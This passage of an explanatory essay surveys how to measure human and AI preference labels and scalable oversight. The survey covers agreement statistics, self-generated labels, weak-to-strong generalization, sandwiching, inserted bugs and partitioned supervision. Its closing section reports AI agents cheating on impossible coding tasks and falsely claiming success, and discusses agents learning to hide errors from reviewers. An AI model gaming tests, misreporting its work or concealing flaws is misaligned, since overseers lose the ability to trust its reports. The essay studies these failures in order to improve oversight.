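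The paper compares the 70% with the 64% and concludes that AI raters are less consistent with experts than people are. But the researchers chose the 85 pairs mainly because the two human groups had disagreed about them, so these pairs were probably harder. A fair comparison would require everyone to rate the same pairs.

The figures for the 85 pairs are also hard to reconcile with that description. The trained raters differed from both GPT-4 and the outside raters on 9% of the pairs. If "differed" means any mismatch, the two human groups must have agreed on at least 62% of the pairs, which is high for a sample focused on their disagreements.

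A model's score also depends on which items the researchers keep. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used language models to choose the better of two corrections of a sentence, and kept only the pairs on which all three model judgments agreed. Four people then checked 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, which would make 70% overall. Requiring agreement probably selects clearer cases, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

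Developers use such scores to decide how a model should label data. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats existing human preferences as the ground truth and reports that a model matches them more often when it scores two responses separately than when it chooses between them directly. This is a good reason to score responses separately if the goal is to reproduce those preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by defining bias as any departure from human preferences. That definition counts the careful expert in the example as biased, but not the ordinary rater.

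Errors of this kind are easier to see if we split a source's disagreement with human annotators into bias and variance. Bias is how often the source's most common label for an item differs from the most common human label. Variance is how often one of the source's labels differs from its own most common label for that item. Averaging many labels from the same source removes the variance but leaves the bias.

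The ordinary rater in the example has a variance of 25% and no bias, even on the pairs where style misleads most people. If the model always gives the same answer to the same pair, it has no variance and a bias of 10%. "Bias" here means differing from most people, so a mistake that the model shares with them doesn't count as bias.

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early project that used language models to simulate human raters, the simulated raters agreed closely with people and, like them, preferred longer outputs and lists. They also had some biases of their own. Despite the high agreement, the two sources weren't interchangeable, because different training settings worked best with each. The human feedback came from only 13 crowdworkers, so it is a limited guide to what people in general prefer.

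Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models' labels correlated moderately with people's on which response was better, but agreed poorly with them on how much better it was. A simple match rate would also miss this difference. The researchers suggest that the two sets of labels may measure related but different things.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had made for themselves, with no human labels and no help from a stronger model. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiments on persuasive wrong answers.) Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model, meaning one that developers have not yet trained to be an assistant. It gives a set of labels the score

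U = αP − I

To calculate P, the model estimates how likely each item's label is, given the other labeled items. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between P and I.

For example, a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness will assign a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" being true if it has just seen "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" labeled true. Labels that follow the same concept make each other easier to predict, which raises P. But giving every item the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, and without the penalty for contradictions, the method nearly always did this on preference data.

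Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an item and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
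5. Return to step 2.

The search took about two to four steps per item. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and on labels from other sources. Each GPT-4o label was the majority of ten answers.

| Task | Gold or human training labels | Self-generated labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% | 75.1% |
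| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Wen and colleagues say they were skeptical at first because the results were so close to those from training on the real answers. They repeated the experiment with a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

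The Alpaca result is the most relevant to subjective tasks. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method substantially outperforms human labels on Alpaca, and they see potential to train assistants without human labeling. They also suggest that GPT-4o did no better than the human labels because the human data in its training limits its judgment.

But the gold labels for Alpaca are majority votes of four people, while each human training label is one person's judgment. Single labels are noisier, and with only 2,048 training pairs the noise may not average out. The self-generated labels could have led to better results just because they were more consistent. Training on human majority votes as well would help show whether consistency or better judgment explains the difference.

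The difference of 2.5 points, or about 23 pairs, is also small for a test of 933 pairs. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and the paper's errors of ±0.6 and ±0.7 describe only the variation between three training runs. The difference would be statistically significant only if the two models gave different answers on fewer than about 15% of pairs. Even a significant difference would show only that the self-generated labels led to a better match with the majority of four people.

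The author-gender task has known answers because the bloggers reported their own gender. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman. Five human annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs, while the model trained on self-generated labels reached about 80%. This is much stronger evidence than the Alpaca result for the claim that a model can sometimes produce better labels than people. But the human labels on the training pairs were little better than coin flips, so they were easy to beat. Training on GPT-4o's labels also led to a high score, 77.0%.

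In another experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone explained the success of the self-generated labels. They took a set of correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was only as accurate as the self-generated one. They then put each set into prompts as worked examples, and the self-generated labels gave substantially better results every time. Two equally accurate sets of labels can therefore have very different effects. The researchers suspect that the self-generated labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

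The model's understanding may not match what the developer wants. In a stress test, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. Even if the model has a coherent idea of a good poem, a developer who wants something unusual still has to communicate it.

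In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on self-generated labels for 5,000 pairs, and the other from a reward model trained on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants' answers. The assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, while the one trained with them scored higher on math and coding.

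This test is much more realistic than Alpaca, but its result depends on which answers the Opus reward model scores highly. That model might favor the assistant trained on human labels if it was trained on similar labels itself, or the other assistant if it shared Sonnet's pretrained concept of helpfulness. The researchers also report that training with the unsupervised reward model was faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat. But Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can speed up learning by spreading its scores further apart, so speed is weak evidence of better labels.

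In some direct tests of reward models on RewardBench, human labels did better than labels the model generated itself. When Wen and colleagues trained Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs, human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on human labels scored 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-generated labels did slightly better than the same number of human labels. Self-generated labels also did better when the researchers compared 5,000 of them with 512 human labels, which is a reasonable comparison if human labels are scarce.

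Wen and colleagues explain that their method can't exceed what the pretrained model already knows, and they expect it to do better with future models that surpass people at more tasks. Their results also depend heavily on who provided the human labels. Self-generated labels did better than single judgments from crowdworkers on Alpaca, but worse than the same number of Anthropic's production labels when the model was Claude 4 Sonnet, so neither result justifies a general claim about human supervision.

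### Letting a judge choose between assistants

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an influential early study. They found the two comparable for summarizing text and for helpful and harmless dialogue. AI feedback could improve a model even when it came from a model of the same size, or from the model itself before training. A recent review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), still cites this work as a sign that AI feedback can match human feedback at much lower cost.

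Two assistants that a judge likes equally can have very different faults. One might refuse too often and the other write too much, and an overall win rate would not show this. It also might not show a fault that both assistants have, if both sets of labels encouraged it.

The training method can even reverse the result. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to extend a few labels to more data. In a small human evaluation, people compared assistants trained on the probe's labels with assistants trained on 50,000 original labels, about a hundred times as many as the probe had needed.

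The researchers trained the assistants with IPO and DPO, two methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With IPO, people preferred the assistant trained on the probe's labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, they preferred the assistant trained on the original labels. A study using only one of these methods could therefore have reached either conclusion about the labels, depending on the method. Human and automated judges agreed on the winner in all six comparisons, so a different judge would probably not have resolved the conflict.

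### Mixing human and model labels

Developers can use both human and synthetic supervision. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained small reward models on 45,000 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. They used more model labels because these are much cheaper.

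The human labels alone gave the best result, and Gemini's labels alone gave a poor one. Adding 110,000 cheap Gemini labels to the human ones gave a better result than Gemini's labels alone, but didn't improve on the human labels alone.

Driss and colleagues then learned a weight for each training example, giving more influence to examples that helped the reward model on a small, trusted set of preferences. With these weights, Gemini's labels did nearly as well as the human ones, and the mixture did better than either source alone. The weights are a sensible way to use cheap labels, but they make the sources harder to compare, because the weighted model trained on synthetic labels also benefited from the trusted set, which seems to have consisted of Arena users' preferences. The test preferences seem to have come from Arena too, which would favor the human labels.

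The researchers' measure of success may also have put Gemini at a disadvantage. They used the average penalty for each label, which depends on a reward model's confidence as well as its choices. Suppose people split 60/40 over a pair of responses. A reward model that gives the more popular response a 60% chance has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it a 90% chance has a penalty of 0.98, even though both pick the same winner. The second penalty is worse than the 0.69 for a model that always assigns 50%. If Gemini labels similar pairs more consistently than people do, a reward model trained on its labels will be more confident and can get a worse score without making worse choices. Reporting accuracy as well would show how much this mattered.

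Human labels can also look weak when the test labels come from somewhere else. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 Arena preferences and tested it on math, science and coding questions labeled by qualified raters or automatic checks. Its average penalty was 0.663, barely better than always predicting 50%. Learned weights reduced the penalty to 0.557. If a developer had compared another source of labels with Arena's users only on these questions, the other source could easily have scored better.

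*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) is a theoretical study of how to divide a budget among exact labels, human preferences and a model's own guesses. It treats preferences as a middle tier, more informative than the guesses and cheaper than exact labels. This is useful when a developer can buy some exact labels. On a subjective task, even the most expensive labels may be opinions, so the developer has to decide whose opinions to treat as exact labels before dividing the budget.

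### How much of the gap a weak supervisor recovers

A strong model can sometimes learn to do better than the source of its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of the larger model on the true labels. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

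PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on true labels. If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same steps and formula.

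On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. On reward modeling for ChatGPT, it usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Leike, who worked on the experiments, takes this as some evidence that training on human feedback won't keep working as models surpass people, but he points out that people differ from small models.

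In these experiments, high agreement with the training labels was a bad sign, because students often copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors' labels more often than those labels were correct. An adjustment that favored the students' own confident answers reduced this copying, and in a few of its most successful cases the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor.

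Burns and colleagues also found that a student tended to learn more when its supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that random errors, which are very hard to imitate, did more harm than a model's own errors. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues put the labels into prompts, where random errors have less chance to average out than in training on thousands of examples.

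The PGR becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. A one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, but by 25 percentage points when the gap is 4 points.

Noisy test labels shrink the gap between models' scores, which makes the PGR less precise. Suppose 30% of the test labels are wrong at random. Models that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time will then match 58%, 62% and 66% of the labels. The PGR is still 50% on average, because the noise shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. But the gap between the lowest and highest scores has fallen from 20 points to 8, while the sampling error of each score has hardly changed. With 1,000 test items and independent sampling errors, the standard error of the PGR rises from about 8 percentage points to about 23. Testing all three models on the same items would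 reduce this somewhat, but a single PGR from a contested dataset could still be far from the true value.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses the outperforming ratio alongside the PGR. This ratio compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the available true labels, and a value above 1 means the student did better. The comparison is more practical for a developer with a few hundred good labels, who could either train the strong model on them or use them to train a weak supervisor. Calculating the ratio still requires trustworthy test labels.

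For ChatGPT reward modeling, the "true" labels were human preferences. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the majority is wrong on 20% of pairs, a weak supervisor matches the majority 85% of the time and the ceiling model matches it 95% of the time. A student that was right on every pair would match the majority only 80% of the time, so its PGR would be −50%.

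## Measuring supervision without trusted labels

A developer who doesn't trust any labels enough to treat them as a gold standard can test her raters without one. Leike writes that researchers have long done this by observing what happens later or by paying people with more expertise for better labels. He expects both methods to stop working as tasks get harder, and suggests deliberately inserting flaws for raters to find. Researchers also test methods on checkable tasks and hope that the results carry over. Each of these tests relies on assumptions that can fail, though none assumes that raters make independent mistakes.

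### Observing the outcome

An outcome test compares labels with something that happens later. For the answers about sleep, the developer could randomly show each user either the response raters preferred or the one they rejected, then ask two weeks later how the user is sleeping. If the two groups sleep equally well, the labels probably don't predict better sleep, however often the raters agreed.

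The outcome has to be close to the target. Two weeks of slightly better sleep could hide harm to someone with a serious disorder who should have seen a doctor. Outcomes are also noisy, so detecting a difference can take many users. If 50% of users improve after a rejected response and 55% after a preferred one, the developer needs about 1,600 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She can spread those users over hundreds of pairs, but the result will then apply to the labels as a whole, not to any particular label.

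Outcomes are known sooner for code, because a developer can run it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Raters liked its critiques, and the researchers also tested whether critiques made people more accurate. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the model had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant. Leike, who managed the team, calls this experiment the real test and its result "a resounding 'maybe'".

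McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but used little computing power on the critiques. A current model might well help more. Still, how much raters liked a critique was a poor measure of whether it helped them.

Some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for. Leike's example is whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone, which nobody should test by letting the agent act. Other tasks have no outcome apart from people's opinions. A developer can observe whether children ask to hear a goldfish poem again, but that measures their enjoyment, which may not be what she means by a good poem.

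### Asking better-informed experts

Sandwiching compares raters with experts on the task. The name refers to the model being between the two groups, more capable than the raters but less capable than the experts. Researchers can use it to test ways of helping raters. For example, they could ask people without medical training to judge advice about insomnia, first alone and then with an AI assistant, and count how often each set of judgments matches those of sleep physicians. If the assistant brings the raters closer to the physicians, it might also help on questions that no available expert can answer.

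Early results on tasks with known answers were encouraging. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people working with a model answered exam and reading comprehension questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone.

On a subjective task, the result depends on which experts the researchers choose. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed so much that a rater could have looked good against one and poor against another. Experts also know more about some parts of a question than others. A sleep physician knows more than most raters about whether advice is safe, but perhaps less about whether a tired patient will finish reading it. The developer should ask physicians about safety and patients about readability, instead of asking physicians which answer is better overall.

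Sandwiching also can't detect mistakes that the experts share with the raters. An assistant that helps on questions physicians can check may still mislead people on harder ones, where no physician could notice.

### Inserting flaws on purpose

A developer can make a test pair by copying a response and damaging the copy. For example, she could take an answer about sleep and add a recommendation to drink a glass of wine at bedtime. She doesn't need to know how good the original was, because the damaged copy is almost certainly worse. How often raters choose the original measures how well they notice this kind of flaw.

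The person who inserts a flaw has to know that it is one. If she believes that a drink before bed helps people sleep, she won't think of inserting that advice as a flaw, so the test is likely to miss mistakes that everyone makes. Leike also warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that making them natural is quite difficult. A rater who spots an inserted flaw may still miss the subtler errors that models make by themselves.

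McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Compared with natural bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's code, the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

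Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but they preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs, and the researchers found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A developer who had tested it only on inserted bugs would have overestimated its advantage over human reviewers on natural ones.

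The natural bugs were not representative either, because the researchers could include only those a rater had already noticed. Neither set covered natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

Raters in the study agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular inserted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data. Agreement was significantly higher for code with inserted bugs.

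Raters agreed more about the inserted bugs, but they also saw a description of each one, and they had no such reference for the ordinary code. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that inserted bugs are easier to agree about than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute it to the description. The description made part of the raters' task checkable, because they could look for a specific bug in each critique. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing raters natural bugs both with and without descriptions.

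They also trained critics without any inserted bugs, and GPT-4 rated these critics much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that lower agreement between raters produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but many unaltered answers contain no serious bug, so they would be less useful for training a critic even if raters agreed perfectly.

A developer can also train a model to insert the flaws. Leike suggests making them as subtle and severe as possible, to find out which ones the raters miss. Flaws written by a model might resemble natural errors more closely than flaws written by contractors, but the developer would still need a way to confirm that each one made the response worse.

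### Carrying results over from checkable tasks

A method that works on questions with known answers may not work as well on questions without them. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the method worked much less well in reward modeling than on standard language tasks. Leike points out that anyone who saw only the results for language tasks would have expected it to do much better in reward modeling.

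*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests two families of methods under harder conditions. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy questions with known answers and relies on it to apply what it learned to harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation, such as Wen and colleagues' internal coherence method, uses no known answers.

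The researchers argue that earlier tests were too favorable. In the usual datasets, correctness is the most noticeable difference between examples, the training set contains similar numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and every question has an answer the model could know. They built datasets without these advantages and tested prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

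| Challenge | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting feature | Pick the correct solution to a math problem after reading that a professor agrees with one of them, chosen at random | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| A distracting feature | The same, with unusual punctuation in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| A distracting feature | The same, with one solution in a different tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
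| A distracting feature | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely than correctness |
| An unbalanced training set | Distinguish malicious from safe computer commands after training on 99 or 100% safe ones | Only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 |
| Questions without an answer | Score math solutions mixed with political opinions | All methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math |

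The professor's opinion is the most worrying example for preference labels. It was unrelated to which solution was correct, yet it influenced most methods. Length or a confident tone could have the same effect when a model judges chatbot responses, and a developer without true labels would struggle to notice.

Easy-to-hard generalization still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the malicious commands with the 70-billion-parameter model, because the method's training data didn't include the unbalanced examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67. On the math problems, some unsupervised probes surprised the researchers by doing as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but they did significantly worse when all the solutions were right.

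Canavan and colleagues measured overconfidence by the share of the variation in scores that came from the math solutions. An ideal method would approach 100%, because it would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and all the opinions middling scores. A method that scored both groups the same way would get 50%, and no method reached 60%.

They also tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combined the scores of many probes in case some of them tracked correctness. The second combined unsupervised training with training on the easy questions. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. In the test of political statements, only ensembles of one type of probe tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning.

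The results may even slightly overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform. A probe can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which, and the researchers used the true labels to decide. But they didn't include methods that fine-tune the whole model, so the study doesn't directly test the self-generated labels that Wen and colleagues used for reward models. Mixing math with political opinions is also artificial, and some methods mainly learned to tell the two datasets apart.

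### Ruling out wrong answers

Sometimes no single expert can confirm the right answer, but many experts can each rule out some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

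Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and a different specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether her answer is right. If she says yes, the developer has an ordinary label, and if she says no, the developer has ruled out one answer.

A correct system never gives the answer that the specialist ruled out. An incorrect one gives it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If the system avoids the ruled-out answer on a share *q* of the questions, its accuracy is therefore

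A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer on 90% of four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each "no" carries less information than an ordinary label, so the developer needs more of them to estimate accuracy equally precisely. If questions have K options and the system's accuracy is A, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many. That is 3.5 times as many for a system that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time on 16-option questions.

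In one test, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 19%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Fifteen times as many "no" labels gave an estimate of 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The two estimates were closer on a larger set of medical abstracts, at 70.4% and 68.8%. Yin and colleagues got the most stable estimates by combining both kinds of label and giving more weight to the more precise one.

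They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organize an AI system's work. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried both the raw share *q* and the corrected accuracy and reported whichever worked better.

The researchers generated the "no" labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments tested the statistics but not whether real specialists would be reliable. Specialists' mistakes could distort the results a lot. Suppose specialists wrongly rule out the right answer 10% of the time when it is their own, and these mistakes are independent of the system's. With four options, a system that is right 90% of the time would then appear to be right only 82% of the time.

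The method also needs a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right. This requirement can fail in medicine because a patient can have two illnesses, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists' fields may overlap. They suggest that some open-ended problems could fit this format if, for example, engineers responsible for different parts of a product each said whether a fault came from their part. But the method adds nothing for ordinary preference pairs, because ruling out one of two responses is the same as choosing the other. There is also no wrong answer to rule out if two goldfish poems are equally good.

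### Whether people can judge AI research

The difficulties are greatest when AI agents do research that people find hard to check. One example is alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new system is safe.

On tasks such as judging how much an experiment on one model shows about another, training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, so approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

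Training can make the research better or worse, depending on how often an agent learns to hide an error instead of fixing it. Suppose that 75 out of 100 papers are sound, 20 contain an obvious error and 5 contain a hidden one. Reviewers reject only the 20, so about 6% of the papers they approve are wrong. If the agent learns to fix all the obvious errors, reviewers approve every paper and 5% are wrong. If it fixes half of them and hides the other half, 15% are wrong. In both cases, reviewers miss every remaining error.

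Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive answers is evidence that this can happen, because training made people much more likely to accept wrong answers but barely improved accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so although these figures are evidence that agents mislead, they aren't evidence that reviewers fail to notice.

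Combining many results is also risky because they can share an error. Ten papers might each give some evidence that a new system is safe, but all ten could be wrong if they depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues note that science usually corrects such mistakes through later experiments. In this case, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

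The best reply is that judging work is often easier than producing it, and that AI systems can make judging easier still. Leike expects this of alignment research in particular. A reviewer who could not have found a bug alone may be able to confirm it once an AI assistant points to the line. A second assistant could then check the first one's criticism.

A test of CriticGPT, a model that critiques answers, suggests that raters who work alone can agree that an answer is flawless and still miss faults they would accept if someone pointed them out. The model reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.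 Some of the difference must come from selection, since the reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and a critique can persuade people of a problem that isn't real.

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an experiment on grade-school math in which one model was trained to convince a small verifier of correct solutions and another to convince it of wrong ones. As training continued, people with 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. However, training for checkable solutions meant that the model solved fewer problems than it probably could have.

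This reply is convincing for errors that a reviewer can confirm after seeing them, such as a bug or an invalid step in a proof. It is less convincing when the reviewer has to decide how relevant an experiment is, because a critic's objection may be as hard to judge as the original claim. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a problem into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in the hardest research.

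Two proposed tests could help measure supervision quality. The first, a form of sandwiching, would have non-experts use an assistant to judge work that experts understand. The second, which resembles an outcome test, would have people and agents try to reproduce the conclusions of research completed after the agent's training data ends. Both would show how well people judge problems that someone has already solved, which may be easier than the problems they will eventually face.

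### What annotation teams check in practice

Most annotation teams have simpler problems, but they also rely heavily on agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation. Eight looked over some of the labels to see whether they seemed right, seven calculated agreement, and four compared labels with gold labels. Several said that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but they felt they needed it to convince other people. Few had checked whether raters gave the same answer when shown an item again. These ten researchers, who work in North America, may not be typical of commercial labeling companies.

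One participant's project shows how a team can raise agreement by recording less detail. Her team labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including suggestions that a woman had wanted sex. When they labeled individual sentences, they disagreed about how to count interrupted exchanges, so they switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement. But a passage that repeated the suggestion three times then counted only once, although repetition might affect a jury.

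Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a problem before trying to fix it. Retraining raters may help if they ignored the instructions, but not if the item lacks the information they need. They suggest letting raters mark an item as impossible to label, which would help distinguish a bad item from bad instructions. They also point out that a label can be unsuitable because of who made it, as when a model's choice appears in a dataset meant to record human preferences.

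Their review found that researchers often can't assess the validity of other people's labels because the documentation is missing. An earlier survey of datasets about negation found that a third had no annotation guidelines. Even when people look through the labels, which is common, they usually don't record it.

For outsiders to assess whether a set of preference labels is valid, its creators would need to report at least the following:

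- the target, including whose preferences or which outcome the labels should track, and the full instructions to raters
- how they chose the prompts and responses, and which items, labels and raters they removed
- who the raters were, and whether any of them used a model
- every rater's individual labels, including ties, repeated judgments and items they couldn't judge
- the results of at least one comparison with evidence from outside the labeling process, such as later outcomes, expert judgments or inserted flaws
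- how well the labels can be predicted from things that shouldn't matter, such as which response was on the left

The outside evidence has to suit the target. If the target is better sleep, the creators could follow up with users on a sample of the pairs. If the target is the goldfish poem that British ten-year-olds prefer, no expert has a better answer than the children, so the creators should compare the contractors' labels with the choices of a random sample of those children.
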